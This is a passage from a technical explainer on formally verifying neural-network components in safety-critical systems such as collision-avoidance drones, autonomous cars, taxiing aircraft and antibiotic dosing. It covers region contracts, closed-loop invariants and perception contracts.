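For a small network that assigns cars to four parking spaces, an exact calculation of one preimage took 3,111 seconds and produced ten polytopes. PREMAP covered 95.7% of that preimage with four polytopes in 1.1 seconds. On nine networks for another aircraft collision-avoidance system, it covered 90.8% on average in about 11 seconds. PREMAP's advantage over a yes-or-no answer is clearest in the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. α,β-CROWN correctly found that the property failed somewhere in the box, while PREMAP returned two polytopes that contained 94.9% of the inputs with the desired output.

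These percentages are shares of the preimage, not of the box. If only half of the box leads to the desired label, covering 90% of the preimage means covering 45% of the box. The percentages are also estimates. Every point in a polytope is guaranteed to get the label, but the researchers estimate the polytopes' share of the preimage from randomly drawn points. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) adds confidence intervals, which were less than one percentage point wide for most of its tasks with 2,000 points. It also extends the method to convolutional networks, which are widely used for images, and applies it to pictures of traffic signs in which a small patch, such as a sticker, can take any colours.

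Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) show in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* that finding every safe input is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Nobody expects an efficient exact algorithm for such problems, so Marzari and colleagues suggest sampling instead. If n random points from a region are all safe, then with confidence 1 − R<sup>n</sup> at least a fraction R of the region is safe. With 919 points, for example, one can be 99% confident that at least 99.5% of the region is safe. Sampling takes much less computation than a proof, but it doesn't produce a verified region. Up to one input in 200 may still be unsafe, and the calculation doesn't show where the unsafe inputs are, so it can't support a contract that covers every input.

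### Possible inputs and actual inputs

All the shares so far are shares of volume, which count every part of the input space equally, but actual inputs aren't spread evenly. Suppose that verified regions fill 5% of the drone's box and that encounters are ten times as dense inside them as outside. The regions then cover 0.5/(0.5 + 0.95), or about 34%, of actual encounters. If encounters are instead a tenth as dense inside as outside, the same regions cover about 0.5%.

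Björklund and colleagues allow for this by giving each sampled point x a weight w(x):

coverage = (sum of w(x) over the points in verified regions) / (sum of w(x) over all points)

The estimate measures coverage by volume if the weights are equal, and coverage of actual inputs if they reflect how often each input occurs. It becomes unreliable when nearly all the weight falls on a few of the sampled points, which the researchers detect by computing an effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². If only 10 of 2,000 points have any weight, and they share it equally, the effective sample size is 10.

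The weights have to come from records of real use. The grid for the drone networks can't supply them, because experts spaced it according to which values they considered important. Neither of the two early papers reports how many real encounters would fall into the verified regions. Frequency may also be the wrong thing to measure. Most aircraft that a drone detects are probably far away and require no turn. Regions around those encounters could cover 99% of the readings in a year of flying and still miss every close approach, which is what the system exists to handle. Björklund and colleagues note that users can give more weight to dangerous conditions instead. Even full coverage of dangerous conditions wouldn't rule out a collision, because that depends on a whole sequence of advisories.

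For images, volume is a nearly useless measure of coverage. If the permitted change in each pixel of a 784-pixel image of a digit grows from 0.06 to 0.07 of the pixel's range, the volume of the region increases by a factor of (7/6)<sup>784</sup>, or more than 10<sup>52</sup>. Both regions are still a negligible part of the space of all possible images, nearly all of which look like random noise.

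The 66% figure for the specially trained classifier concerns real photographs, but it is the share of test images around which the verifier could prove a region once it had the image. A region proved in advance contains a car's next picture only if every pixel is within about two brightness levels of the corresponding pixel in a stored picture. A moving camera will almost never produce such a match. Regions verified beforehand are therefore likely to cover almost none of the street scenes a car's camera actually records, however high the share of test images with a proof.

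### Consistent but wrong

More coverage doesn't help where a verified region has the wrong label. The solver compares the network's label with the cluster's label and isn't given the correct one. If the network is right and the cluster is wrong, the solver returns a counterexample that isn't an error. If both are wrong in the same way, the proof succeeds even though the network misclassifies the inputs.

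The two labels can easily be wrong together, because the same data often determine both. Suppose that in every training picture with a low sun behind the traffic light, the light happens to be green. Clustering will find a pure green cluster there, and the network may learn to output green when there is glare. The verifier can then correctly prove that the network outputs green throughout the region, but the region also contains pictures of red lights in glare, so a car that relies on the proof will drive through a red light.

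A network gives each input only one label, so two overlapping regions with different labels can't both be fully verified (ties between scores aside). If an area contains known examples of both labels, the conflict will usually show up as a cluster with mixed labels or a failed proof. An error shared by all the data in the area won't show up in either way.

In the drone experiment, experts were able to confirm the 18 safe regions because the five readings have a physical meaning and an expert can judge whether a turn is necessary. The risk there is that the correct advisory might change and change back between two neighbouring grid points. Nobody can review a region of images in the same way, because it contains far too many pictures and can be described only in terms of pixels.

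Enlarging regions to increase coverage makes this problem worse. If a region allows any colours in a small patch of an image of a handwritten 3, every picture in the region probably still shows a 3. If the patch is large enough, the region also includes pictures of an 8, and a proof that the network outputs "3" for the whole region would show that it misclassifies those pictures.

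## If every component is correct in its region, is the whole system safe?

Even if every verified region has the right label throughout, the system could still crash, because a region contract covers one input and one output, while safety depends on everything that follows. When a self-driving car steers, it changes its position and therefore what its sensors detect next. This is called a closed loop, because the system's outputs affect its next inputs. Each correct output has to lead to another input in a verified region.

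The 2018 drone contract gives no such assurance. It guarantees "clear of conflict" for encounters within distance 0.28 of its centre. If one unit of scaled distance corresponds to the system's full range of 60,760 feet, two aircraft closing at 1,000 feet per second cover 0.28 units in about 17 seconds. After that, an encounter that started at the centre is outside the region and the guarantee no longer applies, even if no other reading has changed.

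### Regions that a system never leaves

To prove that a system stays safe for a run of any length, engineers need a set of states R with three properties:

- Every possible starting state lies in R.
- From any state in R, one step leads to another state in R, whichever of the outputs allowed by its guarantee the component produces.
- R contains no unsafe state.

A set with the second property is an invariant set, which the system never leaves once inside. Safety then follows by induction. The system starts in R, so it is in R after one step, therefore also after two, and so on.

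A car in a crosswind shows what the second property demands. Let x be the car's distance in metres to the right of the lane's centre, with negative numbers for the left. At each step a network chooses a correction u, and the wind adds a push w:

next x = x + u + w

Suppose that the verifier has checked all positions from −1 to 1 and proved that u is always within 0.2 of −0.5x, so the network roughly halves the car's distance from the centre. If the wind pushes the car by at most 0.2 metres, the next position is at most 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.9 metres from the centre, which is inside the region. The region is invariant. Small changes to the example can break this:

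| Verified region | What the network guarantees | Strongest wind | Farthest next position | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | u within 0.2 of −0.5x | 0.2 | 0.9 | Yes |
| −1 to 1 | u points towards the centre | 0.2 | No limit | No |
| −1 to 1 | u within 0.2 of −0.5x | 0.4 | 1.1 | No |
| −1.2 to 1.2 | u within 0.2 of −0.5x | 0.4 | 1.2 | Yes |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | u within 0.2 of −0.5x | 0.2 | 0.65 | No |

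In the second row, the network is guaranteed to steer in the right direction, a reasonable-sounding definition of correctness. At x = 1, it may output −0.1, and a gust then carries the car to 1.1. It may also output −2.5, which moves the car across the lane to −1.5. Both corrections satisfy the guarantee, yet they take the car to positions where nobody has proved anything about the network.

The last row is more surprising, because its contract is a weaker version of the first one and is certainly true. When a verifier can't handle a region, engineers can usually shrink it until the proof succeeds. But in a closed loop, the wind may be able to push the car out of a small region in a single step. In this example, the region has to extend at least 0.8 metres to each side.

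A failed induction doesn't show that the car is unsafe. In the third row, the car may reach 1.1, but the network might still steer well there. If the verifier can extend the same guarantee to 1.2, a proof becomes possible, as the fourth row shows.

The induction step can be split into two contracts, which *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) joins with a "bridge condition". Under the network contract, if the state is in R, the output satisfies the bridge condition. Under the physics contract, if the output satisfies the bridge condition, the next state is in R. The network contract is a region contract. In the crosswind example, the bridge condition is "u is within 0.2 of −0.5x". Checking the two contracts separately scaled much better than checking the whole step at once, but only with a well-chosen bridge condition. "Towards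 the centre" is too weak to prove the physics contract. A condition that describes the network's behaviour exactly works whenever any condition does, but it puts the entire network back into the physics problem.

### The drone networks in closed loop

The drone networks are among the most popular test cases for neural network verifiers, but most of that work concerns single steps. One standard property requires the network to command a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. A network can satisfy this property and still command the turn too late, or reverse it a few seconds afterwards. Bak and Tran (2022) set out to prove that the system prevents collisions, but found that it was unsafe, as they report in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*.

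They made the task as easy for the system as they reasonably could:

- The sensors are perfect.
- The drone turns at exactly the advised rate, 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, as soon as an advisory appears.
- The intruder flies in a straight line, and both aircraft keep a constant speed.

A collision avoidance system should at least work in these encounters, since real ones are often harder. An encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, and it counts as a collision if they come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. The analysis checks for this once a second, each time the system issues an advisory.

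Following every possible encounter forwards would mean starting from a huge set of states, most of which never lead anywhere near a collision. Bak and Tran therefore search backwards:

1. Divide all collision states into small pieces, 1,267,200 of them in the first attempt.
2. For each piece and each advisory, calculate exactly where the aircraft were one second earlier if the drone was following that advisory.
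3. Run the networks on those earlier states, and keep only the states for which a network would really have issued that advisory.
4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, no encounter can end in this piece. If the search reaches a state with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, it has found a complete path from a permitted start to a collision.

The third step has to cover every state in a piece, and each piece contains infinitely many. Bak and Tran make this possible by changing the system so that it rounds positions to a grid of 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and the heading to 1.5 degrees before a network runs. All states in one grid cell then receive the same advisory, so running the network once gives the advisory for the whole cell. This method needs no neural network verifier and works for networks of any size, as long as they have few inputs.

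The rounded system differs from the original, so the researchers have to replay each collision path without rounding. If the original system avoids the collision, they halve the size of the cells and search again. They prove that this process eventually ends, either by showing that the rounded system is safe or by finding a real collision in the original.

Finding a collision in the original system usually took less than a minute over its full operating range, in which the drone flies at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at up to 1,200. In one case, a fast intruder approaches a slow drone. The network commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the drone is too slow to get out of the way. Checking each output separately would not flag this, because turning at the first opportunity is correct. Bak and Tran suggest extending the system's range, which would probably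 mean retraining the networks.

The network causes another collision by turning the drone back into the path of an intruder behind it, when the drone was already moving away from that path. In a third case, which lasts 159 seconds, the advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, as the intruder's bearing passes from −180 to 180 degrees. These bearings are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range, so a tiny movement of the aircraft makes the input jump from one end to the other.

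Because many of the collisions involved a slow drone, Bak and Tran then restricted the drone's speed:

| Drone's speed (feet per second) | Result |
|---|---|
| 100–1,200 | The original system collides |
| 950–1,000 | The original system collides, for example at 964.1 |
| 1,000–1,200 | Proof that the rounded system never collides |

The proof used a finer grid, with cells of 250 feet and 50 feet per second, and checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. It applies only to the rounded system. No one has proved the original networks safe at these speeds or found a collision. An engineer could close this gap by building the rounding step into the aircraft, and Bak and Tran think such a design could be attractive for certification because it behaves like a large lookup table. However, the designers introduced the networks to replace a lookup table about 1,000 times their size.

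The safe range also has little practical use, because it corresponds to about 1,100 to 1,300 km/h, close to the speed of sound. Few drones fly that fast, so the proof would cover almost none of the encounters that actual drones have.

Bak and Tran also tested how well random simulation finds the same problem. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters in which the aircraft stay level with each other, and another 100 batches in which their vertical separation changes. The level batches averaged 17.07 collisions, or about one in 88,000 encounters. The other batches averaged 0.07, or about one in 21 million, so roughly 93% of them would have contained no collision. A team that ran only one such batch would most likely have concluded that the system was safe. The simulations also missed the more extreme cases. With changing vertical separation, the fastest drone that collided in simulation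 was flying at 343 feet per second, compared with 964.1 in the backward search.

These frequencies don't predict accidents in service, because the simulations drew speeds and angles evenly from the whole operating range and the networks are an early prototype. But Gopinath and colleagues proved these same networks safe in some input regions in 2017, and those proofs remain valid. An encounter can pass through verified regions for part of its course and still end in a collision.

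### Joining regions end to end

Finding one invariant set for a long and varied task can be very hard. Engineers can instead divide the task into stages, each with a start region and an end region. They then prove that the system travels safely from anywhere in a stage's start region to its end region, and that this end region lies inside the start region of whichever stage comes next. This is Hoare's method for programs, in which each postcondition implies the next precondition, applied to physical positions.

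In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021) verify a simulated racing car, one-tenth the size of a real one, segment by segment. The track is 1.5 metres wide and has five kinds of segment: straights, and left and right turns of 90 or 120 degrees. Neural networks steer the car using 21 laser measurements of the distance to the walls. Any segment may follow any other, so each segment's end region has to fit inside the start regions of all five kinds. If they all fit, the car is safe on every track built from these segments, however long.

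The start region is tiny. The researchers' algorithm computed a region 8 centimetres wide and 24 centimetres long, with headings within a range of about a third of a degree and a fixed speed of 2.4 metres per second. The proof uses a slightly enlarged version. Every segment has to end with the car back in the start region. If someone nudges the car 10 centimetres to one side as it enters a turn, the theorem no longer applies, although the networks may well recover.

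The proof also took about 36,500 hours of computation. For each of the four turns, the researchers split the start region into 1,000 pieces, and each piece took between 6 and 12 hours on average. The neural networks accounted for only about 5% of the total time, so faster neural network verifiers alone would have helped very little. Most of the rest went into computing the car's motion and the many ways the laser beams can hit the walls.

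Straights can be any length, so they need their own induction. Ivanov and colleagues proved that the car returns to a certain region after a fixed number of steps and stays within a larger safe set in the meantime. The more obvious approach, finding a region that the car never leaves, was awkward because a car that points slightly to the right drifts right before the network brings it back, so it briefly leaves most candidate regions. An invariant set is sufficient for safety, but the system doesn't have to be inside it at every step.

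One of the car's networks predicts which kind of segment the car is in, and it can mistake a turn for a straight when the corner is beyond the lasers' 5-metre range. The proof covers the complete controller, including these mistakes, and shows that the car still stays on the track. So component correctness isn't necessary for safety, nor is it sufficient, since the slow drone collided after a correct advisory.

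The same idea can be applied to real maps. In *Compositional and contract-based verification for autonomous driving on road networks*, Liebenwein, Schwarting and colleagues (2017) build a library of separately verified small road models and join them with contracts to cover a whole network. MIT CSAIL, where much of the work took place, gives intersections and road segments as examples. A new type of junction can be added to the library without repeating the earlier proofs. The researchers used this method to certify controllers for parts of Manhattan's road network. All of these chains rely on each link being certain, and links that hold only with some probability need a different calculation.

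### Components that rely on each other

Each stage in a sequence can rely on the one before it, but components that run at the same time may need to rely on each other. For example, a car in a convoy keeps its distance as long as the car ahead doesn't brake too hard, and the car ahead may also adjust to the one behind.

A system can be unsafe even if every component satisfies its contract, because two contracts can each provide what the other assumes without either assumption being true. For example, two components might each pass on the other's last output unchanged. Both satisfy the contract "if the input is 0, the output is 0", but this doesn't guarantee that their outputs are always 0. If both start with a 1, they pass 1s back and forth for ever, and neither breaks its contract, because neither ever receives a 0.

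The argument becomes valid if it includes time and a starting point. Suppose both components start with 0 and each output depends on the input one step earlier. Then there can be no first wrong output, because the input one step before it would still have been 0, and the contract guarantees that an input of 0 produces an output of 0. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) cites Misra and Chandy's 1981 work as an example of this kind of induction. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) builds the delay into the contracts. If the assumption holds at the start of an update period, the guarantee holds until the end of that period, when the next one begins.

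Physical quantities change continuously, so there may be no first moment when something goes wrong. Suppose two quantities a and b both start at 0, a grows at the rate √b, and b grows at the rate √a. If either stays at 0, so does the other, so each satisfies the contract "if the other has stayed at 0, this one has too". But a = b = t²/4 also solves both equations, since its rate of growth is t/2, the square root of t²/4. Both quantities can therefore leave 0 together, and at every moment after the start each contract's assumption has already failed.

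*Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (2024) accordingly distinguishes two ways of satisfying a contract. In the ordinary way, the guarantee lasts as long as the assumption, which is enough for components in a chain. Components in a feedback loop generally need a stronger form, in which the guarantee lasts slightly longer than the assumption. Another solution is to exclude such equations. Tan, Papachristodoulou and Dimarogonas do this in *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (2023) by requiring every rate of change to be locally Lipschitz, which limits how sharply it can react to a small change in its inputs. The square root violates this at 0, where its slope is infinite.

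Even when the logic is sound, the contracts have to be compatible. Tan and colleagues show that a component with more room in which it counts as safe can tolerate larger disturbances from its neighbours, but using more room also makes it disturb them more. Giving every component as much room as possible can therefore make the contracts incompatible.

In their convoy of four vehicles, the requirements get stricter toward the front. The last vehicle stays safe if the speed of the one ahead differs from the leader's by at most 0.86 (the model's units aren't stated). The safe region of the vehicle ahead would allow a difference of 1.56, so the method shrinks that region until it allows only 0.86. With a smaller region, that vehicle can tolerate less deviation in the speed of the next one ahead, and so on up the convoy. The first vehicle behind the leader can tolerate a deviation of only 0.14.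 This is enough because the leader's deviation from its own speed is zero, but it suggests that a much longer convoy could use up the tolerance.

A ring of heated rooms has no leader, so each room depends on neighbours that depend on it. Every room starts between 24 and 26 degrees and has to stay between 20 and 30:

| Round | Each room tolerates neighbours between | Each room stays between | Do the contracts fit? |
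|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.9 and 27.1 | 20 and 30 | No |
| 2 | 23.3 and 26.7 | 23.8 and 26.2 | Yes |

In the first round, a neighbouring room at 21 degrees satisfies its own contract but violates the other room's assumption. In the second round, the method requires each room to stay between 22.9 and 27.1 degrees, and with this stricter requirement the proof succeeds for a ring of any number of rooms. The procedure is instructive, but the published constants can't all be right, because with the heating they describe, rooms that all start at 25 degrees would cool to about 12. If the method finds no compatible contracts, the system may still be safe, since the method searches only for sets of particular shapes.

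### Guarantees without a time limit

Many closed-loop verifiers calculate which states the system can reach from a set of initial states after each step, up to a fixed limit, instead of searching for an invariant set. The limit is hard to remove because small errors accumulate. For example, if x starts between 0 and 1 and a controller subtracts half of x at every step, the true range halves each time. A tool that treats x and the correction as unrelated has to allow for an x of 0 with a correction of 0.5, so it calculates a range from −0.5 to 1 after one step and from −1 to 1.25 after two. After ten steps, its range is about 58 wide, while the true one is less than 0.001.

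Better tools keep track of the connection between the two numbers. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) describe one in *Closing the Loop*. It treats the physics and the network at every step as a single large calculation. Where the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases, as the best verifiers do for networks on their own. They report significant improvements over earlier tools, but they still define safety over a fixed number of steps. They also write that state-of-the-art solvers can't yet handle the network sizes and physics of real autonomous systems.

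A cruise control has to be safe however long the trip is. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) show in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that a proof without a time limit is possible if somebody has already solved the control problem in general terms. Their method, VerSAILLE, has three steps:

1. Take a control envelope, a set of rules that specifies which actions are permitted in each state but leaves the choice among them open. For a car behind another car, full braking is always permitted, and acceleration is permitted if the gap is large enough.
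2. Prove that every controller that follows these rules is safe for ever. Differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that control physical motion, makes this possible, and the proof includes an invariant set.
3. Verify that the network chooses a permitted action in every state of the invariant set.

The last step is a region contract about a single decision, with no reference to time. The region comes from the physics of the problem, which makes it invariant by construction, whereas DeepSafe's regions come from clusters of known inputs. The network can behave arbitrarily outside the region, for example in states where the cars have already crashed.

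Conditions of this kind usually involve products and squares of the inputs, which standard neural network verifiers can't handle. Teuber and colleagues wrote a tool that splits such a condition into simpler ones and then checks each apparent counterexample exactly. For the cruise control, the tool took between 47 and 300 seconds to prove a network safe or list all of its failures. For a controller that steers an airship in gusty wind, the tool showed that the network was unsafe in large parts of the input space. The network had still performed very well in tests because the dangerous gusts were too unlikely to appear in them.

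Their main test was VCAS, a set of networks that advise pilots to climb or descend. (*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, from 2026, describes VCAS as a proof of concept inspired by early prototypes of the real system.) As with the horizontal networks, a different one applies depending on the previous advisory. Against an intruder in level flight, the results were:

| Previous advisory | Result | Regions with counterexamples |
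|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0 |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0 |
| Climb or descend at 1,500 ft/min or more (2 networks) | Unsafe | 34,658 and 49,428 |
| The four stronger climb and descend advisories (4 networks) | Unsafe | 5,259 to 11,323 |

In one of the failures, the pilot is already climbing on the system's advice when the network switches to advising a descent, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later.

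The two successful proofs assume that the intruder stays level, and a partial search without this assumption found counterexamples for both networks. The analysis also leaves out the "clear of conflict" advisory. Each proof covers only its own network's advisory. If that network advises a climb, the next advisory comes from the climb network, which is among the six that failed. The induction requires a proof for every network that the system can switch to.

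Network size is another constraint. The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues verified have 270 units, whereas comparable methods without a time limit had handled about 30. Some image classifiers in verification competitions have millions of parameters, but comparing them with these networks is slightly unfair. The competitions mostly check tiny regions around individual images, while an invariant set has to contain everything the system may encounter.

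When the invariant set is simple, the whole proof can be short. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Vancomycert*, which concerns a network that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin every 12 hours. Too high a concentration in the blood can damage the kidneys. The invariant set contains all concentrations c up to a safe limit, and the condition on the network is:

c + (highest concentration that the new dose alone can cause) ≤ safe limit

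If the limit is 20 and the patient is at 14, the new dose may add at most 6 at its peak. The previous dose must already have peaked, so that the old concentration can only fall while the new one rises. The concentration then never exceeds the limit, however many doses are given. A neural network verifier checks that the network meets the condition, and the proof assistant Rocq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, confirms that the condition is sufficient. The network also receives the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, but the safety proof does not use them.

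Sirman and colleagues simplified the body to one well-mixed container to keep the mathematics manageable. Their proof also covers only overdoses, so a network that never gave any vancomycin would satisfy the safety condition while leaving the infection untreated.

In both projects, the hard part, finding an invariant set, was finished before anyone analyzed the network. For vancomycin the set is a single inequality, and for VCAS it came from an earlier published proof about airborne collision avoidance. Ivanov and colleagues had already objected to methods that reduce the safety of a loop to a condition on the network, because finding that condition is essentially the same problem as finding the invariant. Researchers are trying to automate the search. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026), for example, considers systems whose physics is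 modeled partly by a neural network, and computes inner and outer approximations of the largest set in which some choice of controls can keep the system. But better search methods can't help if the network itself is unsafe. Teuber and colleagues found that the main obstacle to applying VerSAILLE to more systems was a shortage of neural controllers that are safe without a time limit.

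## Can the condition be derived from the safety property instead?

DeepSafe builds its regions from clusters of known inputs, so whether a proof about the whole vehicle can use them is partly luck. Engineers can also start from the safety property, analyse the system without the network, and calculate what conditions the network's outputs must meet for the system to be safe. Păsăreanu and colleagues did this in 2023 for an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway.

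### An aircraft on a taxiway

TaxiNet is a 24-layer neural network that receives a camera picture of the taxiway and outputs the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres and the angle between its heading and the line. A controller uses these two numbers to steer the aircraft back towards the line, which changes the next picture, so the system is a closed loop. The project's industry partner set two safety limits. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line, or it leaves the taxiway, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the line, because a larger angle would make it hard to manoeuvre.

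The researchers split the system at the network's output. M1 consists of the controller and the aircraft's motion, and M2 of the camera and the network. They model M1 as a machine with finitely many states. The coarsest version has three positions (left of the line, near it or right of it, with boundaries 2.7 metres to each side) and three headings (left, straight or right, with boundaries at about 11.7 degrees). The network therefore has nine possible estimates. The controller can command the aircraft to turn left, go straight or turn right.

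They first check M1 with perfect estimates and find no violation, so the controller is sound in the model. Then they assume the opposite, that any estimate can appear at any moment, however wrong. M1 is unsafe under that assumption, and the task is to find exactly which estimates must be ruled out.

### Computing the weakest assumption

The weakest assumption is the least restrictive condition on the rest of a system under which a component meets a property. The algorithm computes it from M1 and the safety limits alone:

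1. Add error states. Combine M1 with a second machine that moves to an error state when the aircraft exceeds a limit. Hide every step except the aircraft's true positions and the network's estimates.
2. Propagate the errors backwards. If the aircraft can get from some state to the error state without another estimate in between, mark that state as an error too, because the network has no further chance to prevent the violation.
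3. Make the machine deterministic. The same sequence of visible steps may lead to several different states. Merge these into one, and count it as an error if any of them is an error.
4. Complete it. Some sequences never occur in M1. Send them to an extra state where everything is allowed, since there is no reason to restrict them.
5. Remove the error state and every step that leads to it. The sequences that remain are the ones that keep the aircraft within its limits.

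Suppose the aircraft is right of the line and points right, but the network estimates that it is left of the line and points left. The controller then turns right, which takes the heading past its limit in the model. No later estimate can undo that. The backward step therefore identifies the incorrect estimate as the cause, and the last step deletes it from the permitted sequences.

By the accompanying theorem, the whole system satisfies the limits if and only if M2 satisfies the computed assumption, whatever the camera and network. A safety proof needs the "if" half. The "only if" half shows that the assumption is no stronger than necessary, because any M2 that can violate it can also take the modelled aircraft past a limit. Region contracts lack this second half. In the invented sensor example, the network was right about the reading 8.0 even though no contract covered it.

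"Weakest" is relative to the quantities that the assumption may mention. The true position is usually unavailable during operation, which is why the aircraft has the network in the first place. The researchers therefore also derive a version that mentions only the estimates. It is stricter, and for some systems it could be so strict that no network would satisfy it. For TaxiNet it turned out to be small:

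| Possible estimates | States in M1 | States in the assumption | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 |
| 45 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 |
| 153 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 |
| 303 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 |

These times were measured on a MacBook Air. The assumption always has two fewer states than there are possible estimates, which follows from the published model. Each estimate determines a command, and each command always moves the aircraft in the same way, so the starting position and the list of estimates so far determine where the aircraft is. The assumption needs one state for each combination of position and heading that the aircraft can reach, and it can't reach two of them. At the far left, for instance, it never points right, because in the model it points right only after moving right. The assumption is therefore small partly because the model is so simple. On a real taxiway,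 wind and tyre slip would soon make this way of tracking the position unreliable.

### What the network has to get right

From the version that includes true positions, Păsăreanu and colleagues extract requirements that concern one estimate at a time. One of them applies when the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 metres right of the line and points between 11.66 and 35 degrees to the right. The network must then output one of the following:

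- between 2.7 and 8 metres right of the line, pointing 11.66 to 35 degrees to the right
- between 2.7 and 8 metres right of the line, pointing within about 11.7 degrees of straight ahead
- within 2.7 metres of the line, pointing 11.66 to 35 degrees to the right

Only the first of these three estimates is correct, but the other two are harmless because the controller turns left in response to all three. The remaining six estimates make it go straight or turn right, and in the model either command takes the aircraft past a limit.

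The same machine yields a requirement for every state that the aircraft can reach:

| Aircraft's true state | Unsafe commands | Estimates allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Near the line, pointing straight | None | 9 of 9 |
| Near the line, pointing to one side | Turning further to that side | 6 of 9 |
| Left or right of the line, pointing straight | Turning away from the line | 6 of 9 |
| Left or right of the line, pointing away from it | Everything except turning back | 3 of 9 |

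When the aircraft is near the line and points along it, no single estimate can cause a violation. A developer who trains the network only for accuracy would give pictures taken from such positions as much weight as the dangerous ones. The researchers suggest using the derived requirements in training and testing instead, and their industry partner was using them to help decide what to require of the network.

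The difference from accuracy is considerable. The researchers ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images and published how often it makes each kind of mistake. If errors in distance and heading are independent, as their probabilistic model assumes, these rates imply the following for the two most demanding states:

| Aircraft's true state | Both estimates correct | Requirement met |
|---|---|---|
| Left of the line, pointing left | 31% | 97% |
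| Right of the line, pointing right | 31% | 74% |

The network is equally inaccurate in both states. On the left, it usually errs by placing the aircraft near the line but gets the heading right, so the controller still turns back. On the right, it gets the heading wrong almost half the time, and the controller often goes straight on. The derived requirement reveals this serious weakness, which the accuracy figures do not show.

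It also shows that this network doesn't meet its requirement, so the theorem can't be used to prove the aircraft safe. The coarse model treats an aircraft 3 metres from the line like one at 7.9 metres, though the first has far more room for error, so a real aircraft wouldn't necessarily leave the taxiway a quarter of the time in that state. Păsăreanu and colleagues propose using the estimates-only assumption as a runtime monitor, which would stop the system when the network violates that assumption.

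### Perception contracts

A finite machine suits a system with a few hundred possible estimates. A group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign developed a related method, using perception contracts, for quantities that vary continuously. A perception contract bounds the error of a perception component for given states and environment conditions. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares it to knowing that a speedometer is never wrong by more than 5 miles per hour. A driver can then avoid speeding by keeping the needle 5 below the limit.

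For every true state, the contract specifies a set of permitted estimates. It has to satisfy two conditions:

- Conformance: in every state and environment that the contract covers, the component's estimate lies in the permitted set.
- Correctness: the system is safe as long as every estimate lies in the permitted set, whichever member of the set it is.

Larger sets of permitted estimates make conformance easier but correctness harder. A contract that permits every estimate has perfect conformance, but hardly any controller would be safe under it.

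Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) presented an early version of the method in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*. They ran a lane-detection network on simulated images with known true positions and fitted a simple formula to its typical estimate in each state. They then analysed the controller's program to find the largest set of estimates around that typical value for which the car stays safe. The safety property therefore determines the size of each set, but its centre comes from the data. For a car in its lane and a robot between rows of corn, over 90% of the network's estimates fell inside the sets under some conditions. The match was poor in other parts of the state space, where the safety requirement left very little room for error.

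The error bound has to vary with the state because the same error is more dangerous in some states than in others. A car in the middle of its lane can tolerate a larger error than one at the edge and pointing outwards. The bound also depends on the environment. *Assuring Safety of Vision-Based Swarm Formation Control* (2022) measured how well drones estimate their distance from one another in simulated fog, and found that the error bound grows much faster with distance when the fog is thicker. A single worst-case bound for all distances and weather would be true but probably too loose for a safety proof.

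In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) start with an invariant set for a car with perfect perception, and permit any estimate that keeps the car inside it. Their first invariant was too strict because it required the car to get closer to the centre of the lane, and better aligned with it, at every step. A car slightly to the right of the centre violates this if the network places it slightly to the left, even though the car is in no danger. After they dropped the requirement for cars that were already close to the centre and well aligned, the method found contracts for all 30 regions of the state space where no training image had caused a violation. In the other ten regions, the network's errors on some training images broke the invariant, so no valid contract could include every training image.

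One of their contracts applies when the car is 0.6 to 1.2 metres left of the centre and points 6 to 9 degrees back towards it. The contract adds the distance error in metres to the heading error in radians. If the sum is below 0.163, the heading error need only be below 0.132 radians, or about 7.6 degrees. Sums up to 0.415 are allowed if another inequality also holds. The errors are signed, and these limits apply only in the positive direction. The contract is hardly easier to interpret than the drone region with radius 0.28, and Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could write such contracts by hand. But unlike the drone region, its limits come from what the car can tolerate.

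Researchers disagree about which condition to aim for. Păsăreanu and colleagues compute the most general one, called the weakest assumption, and engineers can do this before any network exists. Astorga and colleagues argue that for a continuous system this condition may be too complicated to write down in any manageable logic, so they settle for a narrower one, called a perception contract, that fits the mistakes a particular network makes. Because the contract is narrower, a network that violates it may still be safe, whereas one that violates the weakest assumption is unsafe, at least in the model.

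### Landing an aircraft and flying through gates

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to two harder tasks. In the first, an aircraft descends towards a runway from 2.3 kilometres away and 120 metres up. A neural network finds known points of the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation estimates the aircraft's position from them. The aircraft must stay within a series of boxes that shrink as it approaches, or abort the landing.

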